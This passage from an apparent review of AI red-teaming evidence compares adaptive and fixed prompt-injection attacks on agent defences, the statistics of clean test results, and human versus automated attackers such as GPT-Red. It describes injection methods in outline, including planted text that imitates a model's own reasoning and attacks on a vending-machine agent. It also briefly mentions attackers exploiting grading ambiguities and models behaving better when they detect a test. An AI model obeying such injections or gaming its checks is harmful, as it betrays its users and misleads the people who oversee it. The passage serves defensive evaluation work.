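The same researchers held an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people took part. Each challenge paired an AgentDojo task with a model, and some included a defence that participants weren't told about. Participants wrote a piece of text, watched what the agent did with it, and tried again. Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge.

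The share of individual submissions that succeeded was much lower. With MELON in place, it ranged from 0.0 to 2.4 per cent, depending on the model. Where a challenge was beaten but the printed rate is 0.0 per cent, fewer than one submission in 2,000 worked. The attack success rate was therefore 100 per cent counted by goals, but sometimes close to zero counted by attempts. The 100 per cent figure is the relevant one for a company worried about one determined attacker.

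The researchers could compare people with the search program on 29 of the scenarios. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent of them. This comparison favours the people, because many of them attacked each scenario independently and the program had only one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75 per cent, and the other two scored lower than the program.

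The experiments also produced false successes. One attacking program learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which exploited a tendency of language models rather than a weakness in the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked every automated success by hand. In the competition, human judges reviewed appeals when AgentDojo's automatic judge seemed to have made a mistake.

### Google's tests of Gemini

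*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, published a few months earlier by Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), includes a comparison with a stronger non-adaptive test. Seven of these researchers also worked on the study of 12 defences, so the two studies are not independent.

They ran three attack programs against Gemini 2.0 with no defence, then replayed the resulting prompts as a transfer attack on the same model with each of eight defences added. They then ran the three programs directly against each defended model. In every case the attacker wanted the model to leak a user's passport number through a calendar entry. The table shows the highest success rate among the three programs.

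| Defence | Replayed prompts | New search against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks added to the instructions | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the incoming text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the incoming text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Model reviews its own reply | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier compares the reply with the incoming text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
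| Classifier compares the reply with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adapting raised the best result against six of the eight defences. When each program is counted separately, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the replay in 16 of 24 cases and worse in the other eight, sometimes by a lot. A tester who had only searched directly against the first of the two classifiers would have reported a success rate of 14.8 per cent, even though existing prompts could beat it 68.2 per cent of the time.

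Shi and colleagues suspect that some defended models give a search program poor feedback. If a filter blocks nearly everything, the program cannot identify which attempts came closer to succeeding, even though a successful prompt exists. They recommend testing with both kinds of attack. Their last classifier held up against both, but they warn that the classifier and the warning message may be too closely fitted to this simple scenario, because the attacker needed only one extra action from the model.

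Their results for the next model show what a fixed suite can hide. Google trained Gemini 2.5 partly on attacks that the same programs had generated. The researchers then sent it 1,799 prompts from earlier attacks on Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 18 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent on the old model. When they let the programs attack Gemini 2.5 directly, one program succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time in the calendar scenario, only slightly less than its 100 per cent on Gemini 2.0.

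The two tests covered different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The new model had also improved. The same program's success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8 to 53.6 per cent, and another program, which adds strings of random text, almost stopped working. But Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped at the 1,799 prompts.

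### Later support and exceptions

Work from 2026 mostly agrees, but with smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) comes closest to a replication. It retested several defences, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, on two small models. On one model, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average and the best adaptive attack 41.8 per cent. On the other, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) also reports that two adaptive attacks defeated two unchanging defences on HarmBench. Both papers propose their own defences, so their authors have a reason to want existing ones to fail.

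A fixed suite can also lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to resist attack, ACT and BCT. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, one set of fixed attacks succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time against BCT and 29.6 per cent against ACT. But a program trained to attack each defended model succeeded 57.4 per cent of the time against BCT and 37.0 per cent against ACT. The paper promotes ACT, so an independent replication would be useful. A reversed ranking is a more serious problem for fixed suites than success rates that are too low, because a company can allow for a test that makes every defence look somewhat safer than it is.

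Adapting attacks doesn't always help. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026), choosing attacks with the defence in mind raised the remaining risk from 0.57 to 0.87 on one of Google's Gemma models, but only from 0.037 to 0.044 on a Qwen model. With fewer trial runs for choosing the attack, the effect on the Qwen model reversed. *False Floors* (2026) reports no gain for an attacker who could pick one template to use on every model, with a success rate of 70.2 per cent compared with 70.3 for the fixed template. However, the fixed template was already the most successful in the collection, so this attacker had nothing better to switch to.

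The designs that Nasr and colleagues did not test may also be an exception. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system built so that untrusted text cannot authorise an action. Attackers of several kinds adapted to the system over 30 scenarios, and none broke that guarantee. However, the developers ran this test themselves and gave the attacker a budget of only ten. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a tougher protocol for testing CaMeL and similar systems, which control an agent's actions from outside the model. It states that nobody yet knows whether these systems would survive a strong adaptive attack.

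### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Suppose the supplier sends its chatbot 400 improper requests and finds no failure. To see what this is worth, compare two possibilities. Either the chatbot is unsafe and fails on a share *p* of such requests, or it is safe and never fails. A safe chatbot is certain to give a clean result. An unsafe one gives a clean result on *n* requests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, if the requests are independent of one another. The clean result therefore favours "safe" over "unsafe" by a factor of

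1 / (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If an unsafe chatbot would fail on 1 per cent of requests, 400 clean requests multiply the odds that the chatbot is safe by about 56. A supplier who had thought safe and unsafe equally likely should now put the odds at about 56 to 1 in favour of safe. If an unsafe chatbot would fail on one request in a million, the same 400 requests multiply the odds by only about 1.0004, so the supplier has learned almost nothing. It would take about four million clean requests to multiply the odds by 56.

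The same test can thus be good evidence about one failure and useless for another. If the chatbot often reads out a neighbour's balance to anyone who asks, 400 requests will almost certainly reveal it, but they will almost certainly miss a very rare combination of words that makes it disclose the whole customer database.

The share *p* depends on the test as well as the chatbot. A clean result on 80 cases would ordinarily justify 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 4 per cent. GPT-5 Mini had a clean result on AgentDojo's template, and the search program then succeeded against it in 75 per cent of cases. The two results are compatible because the low rate applies only to that template.

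### Why a strong attack is not enough

The supplier can get stronger evidence from fewer clean attempts by using an attack with a higher success rate on unsafe chatbots. If each attempt succeeds 20 per cent of the time on an unsafe chatbot and never on a safe one, 20 clean attempts give a factor of 1 / 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 87. This is more than the 400 requests gave, with a twentieth of the messages.

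Now suppose the attack also appears to succeed 15 per cent of the time on a safe chatbot, perhaps because the judge mistakes invented account numbers for real ones. The factor becomes (0.85 / 0.8)<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.4. The attack is as strong as before, but it no longer distinguishes well between safe and unsafe chatbots. A safe chatbot would produce a clean result only about 4 per cent of the time and an unsafe one about 1 per cent, so a tester who gets a clean result should first check whether the attack was working at all.

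Attacks sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the target. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, showed that mishandling invisible spacing characters could cut a well-known attack's success rate by 28 per cent. The mistake would not have been visible in the text, and the model would have looked safer.

A tester can guard against this by also running the attack on a system known to be unsafe, such as the undefended models in the AgentDojo experiment. The search program succeeded in every case against undefended Gemini, so a low success rate against a defended Gemini would have been evidence about the defence. The template scored 0 per cent on undefended GPT-5 Mini, so its 0 per cent with each defence added gave no evidence about the defences.

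### When attempts depend on one another

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, meaning that one clean result doesn't make the next more likely. Adaptive search violates this assumption because each message builds on earlier ones. If the program starts with an idea that cannot work on this chatbot, its next hundred messages may all fail for the same reason.

Suppose the 20 per cent success rate is an average over many unsafe chatbots, and the attack always works on a fifth of them and never on the rest. The chance that all 20 attempts on an unsafe chatbot are clean is then 80 per cent, the same as for a single attempt, so the factor falls from 87 to 1.25.

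Fixed suites have a milder version of this problem, since they often contain many prompts written from a few templates. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* measures how closely results within a family agree. If the supplier's 400 requests come in families of 25 with a *ρ* of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 118 independent requests. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the factor drops from 56 to about 3.3.

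### Kaur's boundary between frequent and rare harms

Kaur (2026) gives the fullest treatment of this arithmetic in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from a company research group, APIsec Research Labs. Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a clean benchmark, the ceiling is the factor by which the odds change when testers use the whole budget and find nothing. Rescoring or repackaging the results cannot raise it.

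Kaur compares an unsafe model with one that fails half as often, rather than one that never fails. This is closer to what developers usually claim, and it makes clean results weaker evidence. If the unsafe model fails on 1 per cent of prompts, 400 clean prompts give a factor of about 7.5 instead of 56. The table shows how many independent prompts, all clean, a tester would need.

| Shift in the odds towards the safer model | Unsafe model fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
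|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The row a tester needs depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, needs the hundredfold shift. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, no benchmark can produce even a twofold shift if the unsafe model fails less often than about once in 72,000. Kaur argues that for any harm below the boundary, developers should stop building bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, since the true rates are mostly unknown.

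Kaur checks eight suites against these requirements. A suite needs 299 prompts to have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing a model that fails once in 100 prompts, and seven of the eight are large enough. For a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts, a suite needs nearly 3,000, and the largest has 2,100. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would give such a model a clean result 59 per cent of the time. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are enough for frequent harms but fall short by orders of magnitude for rare catastrophic ones.

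Calling this an audit overstates it, because the calculation uses only the size of each suite and assumed failure rates. One of the eight suites measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Kaur acknowledges these limitations, and that the underlying mathematics dates from 1983. The broad conclusion is still hard to dispute, because it follows from the number of prompts. Better prompts would help only by making an unsafe model fail more often.

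The preprint also shows that benchmarks have some value. If an unsafe model would fail on 1 per cent of AdvBench's prompts, it should fail about five times in 520. A model that fails only once is then probably the safer kind, by a factor of nearly 7. In this range, a single failure doesn't prove that a model is unsafe, and a clean result is some evidence that it is safe. However, if a harm is rare but would be catastrophic even once, a single reproducible failure is enough to show that the model can cause it, and clean results can't rule it out, however many prompts are tested.

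A test suite large enough to support a claim that a model rarely fails may still be too small to rank it against a competitor. If one model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and another on 0.5 per cent, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the second fails less often. With HarmBench's 400 text prompts, the chance is about 19 per cent.

Kaur applies the same reasoning to adaptive attacks, but counts a whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and a second requires starting again with a different person or random seed. If a campaign would find a failure in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, one clean campaign still favours the conclusion that the model is acceptable by a factor of 9. A fixed suite would need about 4,400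 prompts to match that when the unsafe model fails once in 1,000. If the campaign would find a failure in 90 per cent of unsafe models but also in 85 per cent of acceptable ones, five clean campaigns together give a factor of only 7.6.

These percentages are invented for illustration, and Kaur says developers almost never publish the real ones. Measuring them requires models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. Even then, a model that behaves better when it detects a test could make the attack look more informative than it is.

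### What this gives each view

The retests support the main factual claim of the adaptive-search view, that adaptive attacks often lead to different conclusions from fixed ones. The differences are large enough to change which model or defence a company would choose. Adaptation can also make rare failures practical to find. If only one message in a million makes an unsafe chatbot fail, but a search program would find such a message half the time, then three clean runs are 8 times as likely with a safe chatbot as with the unsafe one, provided the runs are independent and a safe chatbot never fails. It would take about two million clean replies to random messages to provide equally strong evidence. But the Gemini results show that a tester who uses only adaptive attacks can miss attacks that an old list would have caught. A good red team should therefore run the fixed tests too, whether or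 not they count as red teaming.

Kaur's figures show that a fixed suite can be good evidence, but they don't establish the broad view that running one is red teaming. After 400 independent requests without a failure, the supplier can say with 95 per cent confidence that its chatbot fails on fewer than about 0.75 per cent of requests like these. It would be useful to report this after every update, and the supplier can do so without calling the chatbot "red teamed".

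The competition gives some support to the human-adversary view, because people together beat every scenario that defeated the search program. But the same arithmetic applies to people and programs. If a team of specialists spends two weeks on the chatbot and finds nothing, that is one clean campaign, and its value depends on how often the team would find a fault if there were one. The supplier could estimate this by planting a few known faults in a copy of the chatbot and counting how many the team finds.

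## Whether people still find failures that automated attackers miss

The electricity supplier can plant known faults in a copy of its chatbot and compare how many the specialists and an automated attack each find. Even if the automated attack found most of them, that would not show that the supplier can do without the specialists, because the test includes only faults that somebody had already thought of.

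A tester may be good at some parts of the work and poor at others. One part is reaching a set goal, such as getting a neighbour's balance. Another is finding varied routes to that goal, so that the supplier doesn't fix one weakness and leave nine others. A third is noticing a kind of harm that nobody had listed, as when the supplier's tester realised what a burglar could do with the engineers' schedule. The human-adversary view depends most on noticing unlisted harms, but most measurements concern reaching set goals.

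### People who automated their attacks

Crucible is a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants on 30 of its challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In many challenges, the participant has to extract a secret string of characters from a chatbot. The website checks the string, so nobody has to interpret the chatbot's reply. Participants could type into a chat window or send messages from a program.

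About 2 per cent of the attempts succeeded, but participants eventually solved 48.8 per cent of the challenges they tried. The study's main comparison counts each participant's work on one challenge as a single case, so someone who failed 600 times and then succeeded counts as a success.

| How the participant worked on the challenge | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
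| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both by hand and with automation | 187 | 63.1% |

These figures compare people who used automation with people who didn't, not people with machines. Somebody had to set up each program and decide what it would try, and Crucible gave participants sample code to start from.

Participants also chose whether to automate, and those who did were probably more skilled or more determined. Someone who typed five messages and lost interest counts as a manual failure. Manual sessions averaged 8 attempts and automated sessions 472.5. If every message had the same 2 per cent chance of success, a session of 8 messages would succeed about 15 per cent of the time and one of 472 almost always, so automated sessions could have done better just by sending more messages. The researchers also used the number of messages to help decide which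 sessions were automated, so the automated group was partly selected for persistence. They initially labelled any session with more than 1,000 messages as automated and any with 10 or fewer as manual, then used a statistical classifier and two language models for less obvious cases.

The choice of challenges doesn't seem to explain the gap. The usual success rates of people working by hand imply that they would have solved about 48 per cent of the mix of challenges tried by people who automated, almost the same share as they actually solved. But automation helped very little on the hardest challenge, which received 55,201 attempts. About 6 per cent of the participants who automated solved it, compared with 4 per cent of those who worked by hand.

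Mulla and colleagues suggest that people do better at challenges that need a creative leap. Successful participants took a median of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, but the researchers warn that people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve in a minute. They also contradict themselves about systematic searches, saying in one place that automation is faster and in another that people are. They recommend combining human creativity with automation, although participants who combined the two did worse than those who only automated. That result may also reflect how participants chose their methods, because anyone who turned to a program after failing by hand would count as having combined the two.

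All the researchers work at Dreadnode, which built Crucible. Dreadnode also develops software for automating attacks, so it benefits from the conclusion that automation works better. The paper discusses several of its limitations, but an independent study that assigned people to work by hand or with a program would be much stronger evidence.

### Programs that choose their own methods

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), from the same company, tested language models on 70 Crucible challenges without a person choosing the attacks. Each model received the same description and starter code as human participants. It then wrote and ran its own programs, read the results and tried again, for up to 100 steps. Most models had ten runs at each challenge. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 challenges (61 per cent) and succeeded in 46.9 per cent of its runs.

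The leading models did best at overriding a chatbot's instructions. Even the strongest succeeded less than 26 per cent of the time at breaking into surrounding software or reconstructing information from inside a model. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably succeed more often.

Dawson and colleagues also report that models finished in minutes what typically takes people hours or days, and were more than 5,000 times faster on hard challenges. But the Crucible study timed people from their first submission to their success, including any breaks, so a night's sleep would count as time spent on the challenge. Models don't take such breaks, so the difference in working time may be far smaller than the reported difference.

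A later Dreadnode paper, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describes a test of Meta's Llama Scout in which an operator stated the objectives in ordinary language and an AI agent arranged the attacks. The agent ran 674 attacks and 7,727 trials in about three hours, in pursuit of 68 goals. The paper reports an attack success rate of 85 per cent, but only 401 of the 674 attacks, or 59.5 per cent, ended in full jailbreaks. The 85 per cent may be a share of goals rather than attacks.

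The paper says such work used to take weeks. Its three-hour run used a limited set of attacks and goals, and it estimates that a full assessment would take days. The paper does not formally compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. The run shows that an agent can carry out a large test quickly, but a human team might have found different failures or judged some of the agent's findings unimportant.

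### GPT-Red against human testers

OpenAI's GPT-Red is stronger evidence that a program can outperform people at reaching set goals. OpenAI announced it in July 2026 as an internal model for finding prompt injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* how they trained it through *self-play*, in which an attacking model and several defending models learn by competing with one another.

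Each round begins with an ordinary task, like answering a question from a set of emails. The training software chooses a defender, gives GPT-Red a harmful goal, and specifies where it may plant text, such as the body of one email. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, examines the result and revises the draft before submitting a final version.

The software rejects the attack if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. Otherwise, the defender encounters the attack while doing its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches the harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the task. Training then adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely. As the defenders learn to resist old attacks, GPT-Red has to find new ones. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement-learning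 stage of its recent production models.

An earlier experiment by Wallace and colleagues is relevant to the adaptive-search view. They compared an untrained attacker's success when it made independent attempts with its success when it could revise each attempt after seeing the defender's response, using the same number of queries for both. Revision produced more successes, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. Nasr and colleagues did not make this comparison when they retested 12 defences.

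OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating a public prompt-injection competition from late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's post *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and human testers in 13 per cent. GPT-5.5, from which OpenAI had trained GPT-Red, roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, but did much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red's lead therefore probably comes partly from being able to test its attacks.

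The size of the lead also depends on how OpenAI counted. The post describes the figures as shares of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues describe an average attack success rate. Suppose 13 per cent is the chance that one human attack succeeds. If 14 people tried a scenario independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.87<sup>14</sup> ≈ 86 per cent

which is slightly above GPT-Red's rate. Real groups would do worse than this, because a scenario that defeats one person will often defeat others. But pooling people's results can greatly change the comparison. It may partly explain why people, counted together, did better than a search program in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran.

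GPT-Red can also attack systems in real use. OpenAI gave it a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office, and a simulation to practise in. People chose three goals for the attack, and GPT-Red worked out how to achieve all of them against the real agent: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

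Outsiders cannot easily check these results, because OpenAI built the attacker, the target and the copy of the competition, and keeps GPT-Red for internal use. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red was trained less on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content. They caution that the comparison does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it did not consider. OpenAI plans to continue using human and outside testers.

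### Finding different routes to the same goal

An automated attacker could achieve more of its goals than people do while using the same trick every time. Its results would still help the supplier block that trick, but other attackers might succeed with different methods.

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) say that one reason to collect attacks from people is that existing automated methods "often lead to less diverse attacks". This fits the earlier case in which most of a generator's questions contained the word "invisible". The researchers work at Lakera, an AI security company that runs Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. They released 279,000 of the players' attacks.

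However, they make this claim to explain why they collected the attacks, and the size of the collection doesn't prove it. Thousands of players may have typed much the same request, and the collection contains no comparable set of automated attacks. Gandalf also gives every player the same kind of goal, so it can show how people vary their methods but not much about whether they would notice a different kind of harm.

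Mulla and colleagues contrast two sessions from Crucible. In one, a program sent 614 messages, mostly small variations on a database query, before one of them revealed a hidden table. In the other, a person succeeded on the twelfth message by presenting the request as a guessing game. The researchers picked these sessions to illustrate how the two kinds of attack differ, so they don't establish that human attacks are generally more inventive. A fair comparison would need to sort many successful attacks from both groups by method.

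GPT-Red's training shows that the design of an automated red-teaming program can affect how varied its attacks are. When Wallace and colleagues trained attackers against a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against many defenders with different weaknesses found more varied attacks. In one experiment, the researchers trained an attacker against nine models, then replayed the attacks it found for each model against the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular models.

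An early version of GPT-Red also found a class of attack that OpenAI considered new, in which planted text imitates the target model's own reasoning. The target may then treat the text as a conclusion it has already reached. These attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had trained its models to resist them. Wallace and colleagues note that other researchers discovered the same class independently. A program can therefore sometimes find an attack method without a person supplying it, although people had already listed the goals this one served, such as stealing data.

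Another way to compare the variety of attacks is to fix every failure a program finds in a system, then test whether people's attacks still work. OpenAI did something close to this when it trained GPT-5.6 partly on GPT-Red's attacks, then replayed human attacks from the 2025 competition that it had kept out of training. After the researchers corrected one grading error, none of the human attacks counted as successful. GPT-Red still succeeded in under 4 per cent of its attempts on the competition's scenarios.

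This is some evidence that GPT-Red's attacks covered the routes that people had used. But the test is limited because GPT-5.6 also had other training and the replayed attacks were written by people for older models. To find out what GPT-Red misses, OpenAI would need new people to attack GPT-5.6 and adapt to its replies. It could then repair the model against their attacks and run GPT-Red again to see what they had missed.

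### Noticing a harm that nobody listed

In all of these comparisons, somebody told the attacker what to achieve. This is common in research on automated attacks, where Feffer and colleagues found that nearly all the methods they discuss keep the target requests fixed and compare ways of getting the model to comply. This is sensible for measuring an attack method, but it doesn't test whether the program can recognise a harm that those requests don't cover.

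Feffer and colleagues conclude from their experiment that the harms a test covers are largely "a design decision, not a discovery". But a person following the same instructions could miss the same harms.

The scoring of automated attacks can impose a similar limit. In the Dreadnode system, the severity of a finding depends on how fully the target complied and which category the goal belongs to, so a harm unrelated to the goal would not affect the severity. Operators can correct this by reclassifying findings and changing their severity, but only if they notice the harm.

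The opposite mistake occurred during GPT-Red's development. In one exercise, the target's instructions banned certain symbols, and an attacking model asked the target to reply in Chinese. The checking program counted the reply as a violation. The attacker had found an unexpected way to earn a reward, but most people would see a faulty rule rather than a new kind of harm. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploited ambiguities like this. An automated system therefore needs some way to tell whether a surprising result matters.

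That judgement can take a lot of work, as it did at DEF CON's second generative red-teaming event in 2024. CSET (2024) reports that participants used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, to look for flaws in one language model. A *flaw* was behaviour that significantly contradicted the model card, a document describing how the model and its safeguards were meant to behave. Participants also had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad results. A team worked through the weekend to judge every report by hand.

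CSET argues that software for automating tests cannot decide which flaws to look for, and that what counts as a failure or harm is often subjective and uncertain. The event supports the need for human judges, at least with the tools available then. It gives weaker support to the claim that only people can notice unlisted harms, because the participants had a model card and were not compared with an automated attacker. CSET was also writing about tools that run the tests users give them, whereas newer systems such as AutoRedTeamer choose some of their own tests.

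None of the automated systems discussed so far has been shown to identify a new category of harm. AutoRedTeamer found new cases within a category that people had named, the early Gopher generator suggested groups of people whom a chatbot might insult, and GPT-Red found a new method of attack. These discoveries are useful, but none resembles the tester's realisation that two harmless answers could help a burglar. But the experiments gave the systems little opportunity to identify new categories of harm, so the results are not good evidence that automated systems are unable to do so.

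The evidence for human testers is also limited. Microsoft's case studies show that its testers can imagine harms that a benchmark would miss, but not how often this happens or how many harms the testers overlooked. Supporters of the human-adversary view have examples of this ability, but no measured comparison with a program that was free to look for the same harms.

### How to test for unlisted harms

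A fair experiment would give people and AI agents the same new product and the same open instruction, such as to find ways it could seriously harm someone. For the supplier's chatbot, both would get a description of the service, access to a test copy and the same number of messages. A third group would be people working with agents, as testers at companies such as Microsoft already do.

Before the test, the supplier's staff would write down every harm they expected. The organisers would add harms from published lists, so that testers would not get credit for finding a common harm the staff had forgotten. Testers would not see the combined list. The product should also be new, because an agent's training data might describe a familiar product's failures, and a person might have read about them.

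Each group would submit a limited number of reports explaining what happened, who could be harmed and how to reproduce the result. Without a limit, an agent could submit thousands of speculative harms and leave the judges to find the few that mattered. The organisers would put the reports into the same format so that writing style did not reveal which group wrote them. Judges would decide whether each harm was real, serious and absent from the list. They should record false alarms as well as discoveries, because a tester that submits ten reports to identify one important harm is more useful than one that submits a thousand to identify the same harm.

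The organisers could also build in a few harms that arise only when someone combines harmless answers, and leave them off the staff's list. They could then measure what share of these harms each group found. The open search would still be needed, since a tester might discover something that the organisers had also missed.

A single product would not be enough to compare people with agents. Even if people found an unlisted harm in six out of ten products and agents in three out of ten, the gap could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were 60 and 30 per cent, and people and agents tested separate products, the organisers would need about 42 products per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many new products, so several would probably have to take part. An event like the one at DEF CON could bring together enough testers and judges,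 but it would need many more systems than the single model used in 2024.

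## How the definition changes the amount of testing a developer can report

Suppose the electricity supplier has finished testing its chatbot and must publicly report how much red teaming it did. Its testers, who chose their own aims, spent 800 hours holding 1,200 conversations with the chatbot and got it to fail in 120 of them. An automated attack, which adapted to the chatbot's replies, made 200 attempts at each of 50 goals, or 10,000 in all. It succeeded 500 times and reached 40 of the goals at least once. The supplier also sent its fixed suite of 500 messages 40 times, and 20 of the 20,000 replies gave data away.

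Which of these numbers go into the total depends on the definition of red teaming.

| View | What counts | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-adversary | Conversations | 1,200 | 120 | 10% |
| Adaptive-search | Conversations and automated attack | 11,200 | 620 | 5.5% |
| Broad | Conversations, automated attack and fixed suite | 31,200 | 640 | 2.1% |

The supplier did the same work and found the same faults in every row. But under the broad view, the effort looks 26 times as large as it does under the human-adversary view, and the failure rate looks about a fifth as high. The fixed suite accounts for 64 per cent of the attempts in the last row but only 3 per cent of the failures.

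The supplier could lower the rate further without improving the chatbot. If it sent the suite 400 times instead of 40, and the replies failed as often as before, it could report 211,200 attempts and a failure rate of about 0.4 per cent. The extra runs would use some computing time and teach the supplier very little.

The human-adversary view has the opposite fault, because it leaves out 30,000 of the 31,200 attempts and 520 of the 640 failures. A reader would not learn that a program had reached 40 of the 50 goals. If supporters also count software that people direct closely, the supplier could argue for either 1,200 or 11,200 attempts in a borderline case.

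On the adaptive-search view, the total combines conversations that lasted 40 minutes on average with automated attempts that may have taken seconds. The program made 89 per cent of the attempts, so the overall success rate of 5.5 per cent mostly reflects the program's rate. The supplier could also count each message from a tester as an attempt, rather than each conversation. At 15 messages to a conversation, the testers would have made 18,000 attempts, with a success rate of 0.7 per cent.

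A writer can also mix the definitions, carelessly or deliberately. The supplier might report that its red teaming comprised 31,200 attempts and that its expert testers found 120 failures. Both figures are true, but a reader who divides the failures by the attempts gets a misleading failure rate of 0.4 per cent. A critic could just as truthfully report that attackers achieved 80 per cent of their goals.

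### One try against the best of many

The automated attack succeeded in 5 per cent of its attempts and reached 80 per cent of its goals. Published research contains similar gaps, which have led to doubtful conclusions about which attacks work best. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Microsoft researchers, examines a claim that one attack, Generation Exploitation, is more effective than another, GCG. In the original experiment on a version of Meta's Llama 2, Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89 per cent and GCG had 31 per cent.

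The experimenters counted the two attacks differently. GCG refined a string of text over 500 steps and added it to the harmful prompt, and they took a single reply. For Generation Exploitation, they tried 49 combinations of the settings that control how the model chooses its words and took eight replies with each, so every prompt received 392 replies. A scoring program picked the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether it was harmful.

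If a prompt has a 1 per cent chance of drawing a harmful reply on each try, it will draw at least one in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time. With a single try, it would succeed 1 per cent of the time. The Microsoft researchers liken giving one attack more tries than another to comparing two-year survival on a new medicine with three-year survival on the old one. They suggest a fairer test in which GCG also gets 392 tries, using the strings it produced along the way.

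They then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to the smaller Llama 2 7B, without any attack, and sampled 50 replies to each at a high randomness setting. For 83 per cent of the prompts, at least one reply was judged harmful. An earlier study had tried 17 attack methods on the same model. The best reached 88 per cent, and most stayed below 60. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83 and 88 means little. Llama 2 is also an old model, and newer ones might respond differently. Still, the result shows that anyone who reports a best-of-50 figure for an elaborate attack should first check that it beats sending the plain prompt 50 times.

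A developer that strictly followed the adaptive-search view would not count repetition as red teaming, so its report could leave out a method that did better than most of the named attacks.

Because some prompts are harder than others, a reader can't reliably convert a success rate for one attempt into a rate for many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. Attackers got past this Anthropic model 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would be about 38 and 99 per cent. Similarly, if each attempt in the supplier's automated attack had a 5 per cent chance, 200 attempts would reach practically any goal, but the attack failed to reach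 ten goals.

The success rate by attempts also depends on when the program stops working on a goal. Suppose the supplier's program had moved on to the next goal as soon as it succeeded, and had needed an average of 20 attempts for each of the 40 goals it reached. It would have made 800 attempts at those goals and 2,000 at the other ten. Its success rate would have been 1.4 per cent by attempts (40 in 2,800) and still 80 per cent by goals.

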